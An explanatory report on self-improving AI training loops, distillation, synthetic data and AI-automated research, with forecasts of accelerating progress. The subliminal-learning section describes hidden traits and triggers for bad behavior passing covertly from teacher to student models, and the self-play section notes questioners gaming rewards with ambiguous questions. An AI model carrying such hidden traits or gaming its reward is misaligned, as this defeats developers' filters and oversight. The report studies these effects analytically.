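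The second assumption was wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it preferred the assembled one just 21 percent of the time in round one, and more than half the time only from round four. By then the solver was good enough at the subtasks for the method to work. The first assumption held throughout, though the preference for the solver's answer fell from 88 to about 66 percent.

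J-Zero improved for ten rounds. The table gives its average scores with Qwen3-4B-Base and those of a version whose judge never changed.

| | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge that also trains | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with the fixed judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, so training the judge prolonged the improvement. But the fixed judge alone accounts for most of the gain in both columns. It was a ready-made reward model, already trained to rate answers, with 8 billion weights, twice as many as the solver, so the loop drew on an outside signal from the start. The gains were also much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 1.9 points on the checkable tests and 0.4 on the open-ended tasks.

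### Checks from code and search

In some loops, the outside signal comes from running a program or searching a collection of documents. In Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, one model both sets and solves programming tasks. A task may be to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checks each answer by running code, so a wrong answer isn't treated as correct just because the model gives it often.

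Absolute Zero checks answers reliably by running code, but it was another of the methods whose performance rose and then fell over 15 rounds. Running the code shows whether an answer is correct, but not whether the task was worth practicing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's questioner tended to produce trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged.

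Liu and colleagues describe such a loop as a proposer that sets tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that judges the attempts. They argue that the loop keeps improving only if each round contains more structure that the solver can learn. To estimate how much of this structure a round contains, they train a model on the round's data and add up how much worse the model's predictions were during training than at the end. Trivial text gives a low total because there is little to learn, and so does random noise, because the predictions never improve. Difficult problems that follow learnable patterns give a high total.

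In a small experiment with Absolute Zero's task types, the total fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting improvement.

- The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, and setting and checking tasks must remain easier than solving them.
- The model must gain capacity, through more weights or more computation per answer, as the material becomes richer.
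- The loop must seek out new information from outside that suits the solver's current level.

The experiment shows that the amount of learnable material does not rise by itself, but it did not test whether meeting the three conditions would make it rise. J-Zero supports part of the first condition, since improvement lasted longer when the judge kept training. J-Zero also improved for ten rounds with models of fixed size and no new documents, so the other two conditions are not necessary for a run of that length, though they could matter in longer ones.

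*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) partly meets the third condition. Its questioner searches Wikipedia and writes a question with an answer that the retrieved passages should support. The solver then makes five attempts to find the answer with the same search engine. If k attempts are correct, the questioner's reward is (5 − k)/4, or zero if none are, plus a small amount for following the required format. The reward is therefore highest when exactly one attempt succeeds. In R-Zero, the questioner can earn a full reward with an ambiguous question that divides the solver's answers. *Dr. Zero* also requires at least one attempt to match an answer chosen in advance, which makes the reward harder to game, although the questioner can still write a wrong answer.

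The average scores on seven question-answering tests, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Search agent trained on human questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 38.4 |

The smaller model almost matched an agent that had learned from questions and answers written by people, which is a strong result for a system that wrote its own training questions. The improvement came quickly, but further rounds brought little or no gain to either model. Yue and colleagues attribute some of the larger model's trouble to a technical fault in how the system recorded text over several searches, so a lack of new information may not be the only cause.

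### Whether the gain per round ever rose

If improvement compounded, later rounds would add more than earlier ones. The table compares average gains per round, in percentage points, for three methods. D2Evo starts each round with human-written math problems that the solver gets right between 40 and 80 percent of the time, and its questioner writes new ones like them. GPT-5.2 checks the majority answers to the new problems, and the solver then trains on both sets.

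| Method and model | Earlier gain per round | Later gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.7 (rounds 1 to 3) | 1.0 (rounds 4 and 5) |
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.1 (rounds 1 to 3) | 0.5 (rounds 4 and 5) |
| Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 (round 2) | 0.7 (round 3) |
| Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6 (round 2) | −1.2 (round 3) |
| D2Evo, Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.1 (round 2) | 1.8 (round 3) |
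| D2Evo, Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.4 (round 2) | 1.4 (round 3) |
| D2Evo, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2 (round 2) | 1.9 (round 3) |

R-Quest also improved more slowly in later rounds. Its best score was 51.6 percent in the first five rounds and 51.9 percent in the next five. Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero's scores rose in every round, but do not claim that the gains became larger.

The slowdown also appears when ability is measured as 1/error instead of in percentage points. Exponential growth on this measure would mean cutting errors by the same percentage in every round. On the 4-billion-weight model, R-Diverse cut them by about 5 percent a round in the first three rounds and by 2 percent a round in the last two.

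D2Evo is the exception, most clearly on Llama, where the three rounds added 1.6, 0.2 and 1.9 points. But the number of human problems also varied, from about 600 in the first round to 200 in the second and 400 in the third, so the largest gain came when that number doubled. On the two Qwen models, the first round added 4.6 and 5.3 points, far more than any later round.

The results for individual tests suggest that chance played a part too. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven math tests, which gives 21 series of three gains. The gains grew with each round in only two series, whereas about one in six, or three or four in all, would show this pattern if the order of the gains were random.

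R-Zero's reward, which favors problems the solver gets right about half the time, is a reason to expect no acceleration. R-Diverse came close to this ideal, since in each of its five rounds the previous round's solver could solve between 47 and 51 percent of the new problems. This keeps the problems useful as the solver improves, but each verdict still carries at most one bit, and the number of problems per round stays the same. In the growth model, a perfect questioner of this kind raises the feedback exponent g from below zero to about zero. g would be higher only if better models wrote more problems in each round or problems that taught the solver more.

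## A stronger model that writes training data for a weaker one

The questioner and solver in R-Zero started as copies of the same model, so neither could teach the other much. A much stronger model can instead write training data for a weaker one. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. Developers collect prompts, such as math problems with known answers.
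2. The teacher writes one or more answers to each prompt, including its reasoning.
3. A filter removes answers that are wrong or hard to read.
4. The student trains to reproduce the remaining answers token by token.

Developers who can run the teacher themselves can also use its full probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training data supplies only the next word, Canberra. A teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent, which also tells the student which mistakes are plausible. Training then reduces

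(1 − α)·(loss on the real text) + α·Σ q·log(q/p)

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and α sets how much the teacher counts. The sum is zero when the two models agree.

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The driving models that learned from careful human drivers had the same problem. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this corrects the student in the situations it actually reaches.

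Distillation can take far less compute than learning by trial and error, where an answer thousands of tokens long may receive only one score. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities as a dense reward, with a signal at every token. Trial and error also works only if the student sometimes succeeds, whereas a teacher can show the student a solution. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so it will usually learn nothing from that problem by trial and error.

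### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, a model that learned by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. The training took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek produced R1 through several further stages of training.

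DeepSeek then used 804,745 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. An intermediate version of R1 had answered each one several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct, readable answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and drew partly on the training data of an earlier model. Creating the set took about 5,000 GPU-hours, a twentieth as many as training R1-Zero.

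To compare the two ways of learning, DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | 32B model, trial and error | 32B model, distilled | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

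The model that learned by trial and error wrote more than 5 million answers, over six times as many as the distilled model received, yet it did worse on every test. But the distilled model learned from a teacher model that had needed a great deal of trial and error. Larger distilled models came closer to R1's scores but didn't match them. On AIME, the distilled Qwen models scored 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5 percent with 7 billion and 69.7 percent with 14 billion.

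Distillation has since become a standard step in building models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models that learned first from their teachers' answers and then through on-policy distillation. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised the AIME score of a model with 1.7 billion weights from 10 to above 41 percent within 150 updates. Trial and error reached about 25 percent after 150 updates and 35 percent after 240.

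Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek notes that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

### How good the teacher should be

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured how a student's quality depends on its teacher in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through its loss, L_T. The student's loss fits a formula of the form

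L_S = L_T + G·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B and the exponents are constants (this α is unrelated to the weight above). The second term measures how badly the student imitates the teacher, and it shrinks as a power of size and data. The factor G grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore lowers one term and raises the other, and past some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A larger student can make use of a better teacher.

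Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always matches distillation if the student has enough data or compute. If the compute used to train the teacher is counted too, distilling a single student is never better than ordinary training. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) paired one student design with 24 teachers. The student had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens of real text, with the teacher's probabilities as an additional signal. The table shows the results with the four teachers that had trained longest, on 300 billion tokens. The gains are relative to the same student without a teacher.

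| Teacher's weights | Teacher's accuracy on 15 tests | Student's gain in accuracy | Student's cut in perplexity on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 40.1% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 43.2% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 3.8 billion | 45.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| 8.0 billion | 46.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% |

Lu and Liu conclude that stronger teachers can produce worse students. The evidence that the benefit of a stronger teacher levels off is better than the evidence that it reverses. Two of their models with 3.8 billion weights differed only in their random seed, but their accuracy differed by 1.7 percent, more than the gap between the last two teachers.

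Strength is also a poor guide to choosing a teacher for on-policy distillation. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in a student's correct answers than to those in its wrong ones. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that teachers with extra training by trial and error helped even on problems they could not solve. Stronger teachers trained in the same way as the student were ineffective, even on problems they could solve.

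In the growth model, these results limit the feedback exponent g. For a student of fixed size, a better teacher supplies more useful data only up to a point, after which g falls to zero or below. So a chain in which each student teaches the next would also need successively larger students.

### Students that beat their teachers

A chain of models, each training the next, can improve only if students surpass their teachers. The formula from Busbridge and colleagues rules this out, since it always adds a positive term to the teacher's loss, but some of their students did surpass their teachers. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) states the general condition that the student's advantage on some inputs must outweigh its deficit on the others. Such an advantage can come from several sources.

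Filtering removes the teacher's mistakes. DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of its base model on the filtered examples, which scored 78.1 percent on AIME, against 74.0 percent for the intermediate version of R1 that had written the reasoning answers. AIME has only 30 problems, but one would expect a gain if the student trains only on the teacher's successes. The filter is an outside signal because it compares answers with known solutions.

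Averaging can remove random errors. The next word in a text is partly a matter of chance, and a teacher's probabilities summarize what it has learned from many similar passages. One of Lu and Liu's teachers differed from the student only in its random seed, yet it cut the student's perplexity on unfamiliar text by 3.5 percent. The gain required a lot of extra training, however, because the teacher had used 50 billion tokens of its own. A model of the same size that simply trained on 100 billion tokens had about 11 percent lower perplexity than the student trained without a teacher.

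A student can also combine several teachers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding by trial and error, then merges them into one model through on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve such teachers. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation per batch. The merged model can be better overall than any of its teachers without beating any teacher in that teacher's field. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) warns that learning from new teachers can erode what a student already knows, and uses a frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher to prevent this.

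Finally, the student may have more capacity than the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two versions of a weaker model, from before and after training by trial and error. The stronger student learns from the difference between them, so it can pick up what the training changed without imitating the rest of the weaker model's behavior.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

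The examples so far mostly concern the later stages of training. A teacher can also write some of the text for pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from vast amounts of general text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on different mixtures of text. The synthetic text came from a model with 7 billion weights, which either rephrased web pages or wrote new textbook chapters.

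| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less data, at large data budgets |
| All rephrased | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| All textbooks | Much worse |

The best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. That figure is approximate because the detailed search tested 20 and 50 percent but no share in between.

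A five- to tenfold saving in data is a large but fixed factor. With a learning exponent of 0.3, it would raise ability by a factor of 1.6 to 2 for the same amount of data. The comparison leaves out the compute used to write the text. The web pages were also unfiltered, so careful filtering might have achieved part of the gain.

The benefit seems to shrink as models grow. When Kang and colleagues extended their fitted curves to larger models, the advantage of textbooks got smaller, and models trained only on rephrased text did worse than those trained on web text. These results are extrapolations from small models, and the team says they need checking at a larger scale.

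Making the writer model larger helped only up to a point, which matters more for compounding. A writer with 8 billion weights produced more useful text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion writer, and did worse when rewriting pages in a polished style. The student in this test had only 1 billion weights, so a larger student might have gained more from the largest writer.

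### Traits that the data does not show

A filter can remove wrong answers, but a student model may also inherit traits that no filter can find in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated and extended their experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

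1. A teacher receives an instruction to love, for example, owls.
2. It continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes everything except numbers.
3. A copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of these continuations.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

Students often named the teacher's favorite, and the effect was strongest for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to favor Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Useful abilities and hidden triggers for bad behavior can also pass from teacher to student this way, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

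One explanation, from other work that this paper summarizes, is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. A student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's numbers by shifting in a similar direction, which also changes its answers about animals. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that only five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70 percent of the signal.

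The effect usually requires a teacher and student from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer in either direction. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which traits did transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics. Even with a shared base, van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one model, Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal.

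The training method also matters. These experiments used LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 9 percent to 50 percent at rank 32 but only to 10 percent at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

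This makes subliminal learning look fragile, but it can also happen through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge with a hidden preference to score lists that the student wrote. The student acquired the preference from the scores alone. Loops that use a model as a judge could therefore pass on the judge's traits as well as its standards.

R1's students were built on Qwen and Llama, not on DeepSeek's own base model, so this evidence suggests little risk of hidden transfer. A company meets the main condition for hidden transfer, a shared base model, if it merges experts descended from one base model or has each generation teach a copy of the same base.

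### Catching up and moving ahead

DeepSeek used a short chain of teacher and student models to build R1 itself, and its published scores show how much each step added. Codeforces ratings, which come from programming contests, work like Elo ratings.

| Version | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, trial and error | 77.9% | 50.0% | 1,444 |
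| Dev1 | Base model, thousands of edited examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, trial and error | 74.0% | 63.5% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Base model, the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Dev3, trial and error | 79.8% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to make training examples for Dev1, after people and another model edited them to be easier to read. The Codeforces rating rose 585 points after R1-Zero, and 436 of those points came from the two stages of trial and error. On AIME, the final model scored only 1.9 points above R1-Zero. Much of the purpose of these steps was to make the model readable and helpful, so they were not a pure test of whether reasoning can improve from one model to the next.

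The second stage of trial and error raised the Codeforces rating by 283 points, up from 153 in the first. Compounding would require gains to grow in this way, but the second stage added less than the first on the other two tests, and two stages are too few to show a trend.

So much of the improvement had to come from trial and error because, by the data processing inequality, teaching alone adds no information that neither model already had. A long chain of models teaching models therefore needs something new at each step, such as verified solutions, fresh human text or a teacher with different knowledge. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but similarly concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more trial and error.

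On this evidence, distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up. A weaker model improves quickly while it is far behind its teacher and slowly once it is close, so its gains shrink instead of compounding. Developers also use distillation at the frontier to combine the skills of several expert models into one, but the experts learn those skills by trial and error. Transferring improvements from a weaker model to a stronger one has the most potential to advance the frontier. If developers can do the trial and error on a small model and transfer the improvement to a large one, each advance will take less compute, though the small model still has to make the discovery first.

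## AI systems that do research for their successors

In the loops described so far, greater ability could at best add to the supply of useful data, whereas a better research method makes every later unit of data and computing more productive. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train its successor to the same level with half the computing. Every later training run can use the discovery, and the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which may help it find the next improvement sooner. Farboodi and Veldkamp's one exception to their limit on data-driven growth works the same way, because each discovery adds permanently to the earlier ones.

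AI systems already do some of the research for their successors. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which models choose the training text for later models. In DCLM, a 2024 project, filtering by models mattered most in assembling a good training set. A model with 7 billion weights trained on the result scored 64 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 40 percent less computing than the previous best method. A later system, Craw4LLM, used a model to decide which web pages to download. It came within 5 percent of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21 percent of the pages.

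AI systems also write programs for AI development. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores the new versions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure for building AI. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. But nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed describe systems that improve against a fixed standard, with people auditing the results.

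A 40 percent saving is a one-time gain that makes computing about 1.7 times as productive. Such gains compound only if the better model also finds further savings faster.

### A growth model for research

A standard model from economics shows when that would happen. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI developers get out of each unit of computing, and let R be research effort. The percentage growth of A is

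(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With constant effort, A grows only as t^(1/β). For A to grow exponentially, effort has to keep growing, and A then grows at λ/β times the rate of R. Researchers can therefore estimate λ/β from history. If effort doubled once while efficiency doubled one and a half times, the ratio is about 1.5.

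If AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency would take if λ is 0.6 and the first takes a year.

| β | λ/β | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 12 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 |
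| 0.6 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

Growth is exponential when λ/β is 1 and faster than exponential when it is higher. In the last row, efficiency would reach infinity in less than eight years, so physical limits or something else outside the model would have to stop the growth. Even in the first row, each month adds more than the one before, so gains compound, which rarely happened in the data-only growth model.

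*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from evidence on past progress in algorithms that this loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in the model means a ratio above 1. But the evidence is hard to interpret because AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips over the same years, and either could have caused the progress.

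### Limited chips for experiments

AI systems that do research can multiply as software improves, but their experiments still need chips. Two simple formulas show how much a shortage of chips could limit research. Let L be the amount of AI labor and K the computing available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If more labor can partly make up for a shortage of chips, research effort might be √(L·K). If labor is a weaker substitute for computing, it might be 2/(1/L + 1/K). The table keeps K at 1.

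| AI labor, L | Effort, √(L·K) | Effort, 2/(1/L + 1/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

Under the first formula, λ/β must exceed 2, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate. Under the second, AI researchers can at most double the effort, however many there are, so efficiency eventually grows only as a power of time.

Eth and Davidson examine this bottleneck and a second one, the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. They find possible workarounds that could allow a runaway loop despite both. One is more efficient software, which could reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that K in effect rises along with A. Another is to choose experiments better and learn more from each one.

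### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments. It used eight new research problems on topics such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. In a sample problem that was not part of the test, the goal is to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text in all nine as well as possible.

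1. The model under test describes an experiment in words.
2. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single AI chip and reports the result.
3. The model under test interprets the report and designs the next experiment. This continues until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all.
4. A program scores the chosen solution on data that the model has not seen.

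Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This is like doubling K in the formulas above, at least for experiments that have to run one after another.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, reached 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

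Growth in final scores did not accelerate. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The shape of the learning curve may explain much of the difference. Scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small lead in score corresponds to a large saving in chip time. If the score is proportional to chip time raised to the power 0.2, a model that finishes 10 percent above the expert passes the expert's final score after 62 percent of the time, which is a multiplier of 1.6. Finishing with twice the expert's score would take a multiplier of 32. A company that wants the same result sooner therefore gains much more than one that wants the best result by a fixed date.

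The fast trend covers at most ten months, or about three doublings. It runs across successive models but isn't the output of a loop, because nothing the models discovered in TasteVal went into training the next ones. Each new model also reflects additional computing and human work, and Jaffe and Sherburn say the skill may be improving as a by-product of general progress.

Their figures allow a rough check on that, because they also plot the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general ability. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Combined with the doubling times, this implies that the leading models gained about 1.1 points a month before the break and 1.5 after it. General progress therefore became about 1.4 times as fast, and the rest of the change came from experimental skill growing faster relative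 to general ability. Neither number measures how much research by AI systems contributed.

The solutions were not very original. A language model sorted 540 of the submitted solutions into four classes, according to whether they tuned an existing recipe, combined published components, changed a component's structure or invented a new component. It found no inventions among them or among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20 percent tuned an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published components and 8 percent changed a component's structure. At this scale, good research apparently consists mostly of recombination, so the lack of inventions does not set the models apart from people. It is unclear whether either could keep up the pace once the useful combinations run out.

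The experts were better at recognizing when an improvement was due to luck. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment. The models also depended on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell to 49 and 40 percent of their usual values, though with so few problems neither drop was statistically significant.

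### When the loop would sustain itself

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing forecasting models. One, by Cunningham and colleagues, is for forecasting when AI could keep algorithmic progress going by itself. The condition resembles the one on λ/β, in that greater ability must raise research effort fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. To meet it, each ECI point has to raise effort by about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from reports of how much AI helps researchers that each point raises effort by about 9 percent, which would be too little for progress to sustain itself.

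Their estimate left out the gains from choosing experiments better. On the TasteVal trend, these gains make experimental computing about 16 percent more productive per ECI point, just short of the threshold at which the loop sustains itself. When they are added to the other effects, the result depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop passes the threshold for most of the plausible range of the return to better researchers, which is uncertain. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

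The second model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its scenarios, better research judgment alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, this happened in 51 percent of simulations. Using the TasteVal trend raised the share to 88 percent and moved the median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on the three-month trend, or more precisely its equivalent in ECI points, continuing for years, and on skills that TasteVal does not measure improving just as quickly.

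### Choosing what to study

The most important unmeasured skill is choosing which problems to work on. Chen and colleagues identify it as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. TasteVal did not test this skill, because people had already chosen the problem and defined success.

Models do less well when they have to choose between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while agreement among humans was estimated at 77 percent. Random guessing would score at least as high as Fable 5 about one time in 25.

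Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate program then attempted all 415 proposals, and three models judged the results. The judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those as also going beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The six models' first choice matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would, but the study does not show that it beat taking the first experiment the model wrote down. The study therefore gives much clearer evidence that these models can produce worthwhile ideas than that they can tell which ones to pursue.

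*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's capabilities index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be especially harmful in a loop where models judge their own research, because it would let errors through, as R-Zero's majority votes did.

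TasteVal's results on persistence are more favorable, likely because its models could see a numerical score after every attempt, whereas a research report does not come with one. Fable 5.1 still improved after 30 hours of chip time in 43 percent of its runs, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up the development of whole models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because tests of individual skills cannot show this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, including unreleased models' scores.

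The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index is roughly logarithmic, like Elo, so a steepening line means faster than exponential growth, at least for a time. This is the only loop considered so far in which a leading system's rate of progress has clearly risen on a roughly logarithmic scale.

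The interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the increase. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone could instead show one jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate therefore depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

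The cause is even harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The timing supports that caution. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research and development work in February 2026, months after the acceleration began, and more than 26 percent in August. AI can help a great deal without leading the work, but the growth in its role after February cannot explain an acceleration that had already begun.

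Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model. If these reports were accurate and applied to all research, a 12-fold increase in labor would have produced only a 1.9-fold increase in progress, which means progress grew as labor to the power of about 0.26. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or something other than their labor, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress. METR did not see evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted that analysis and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

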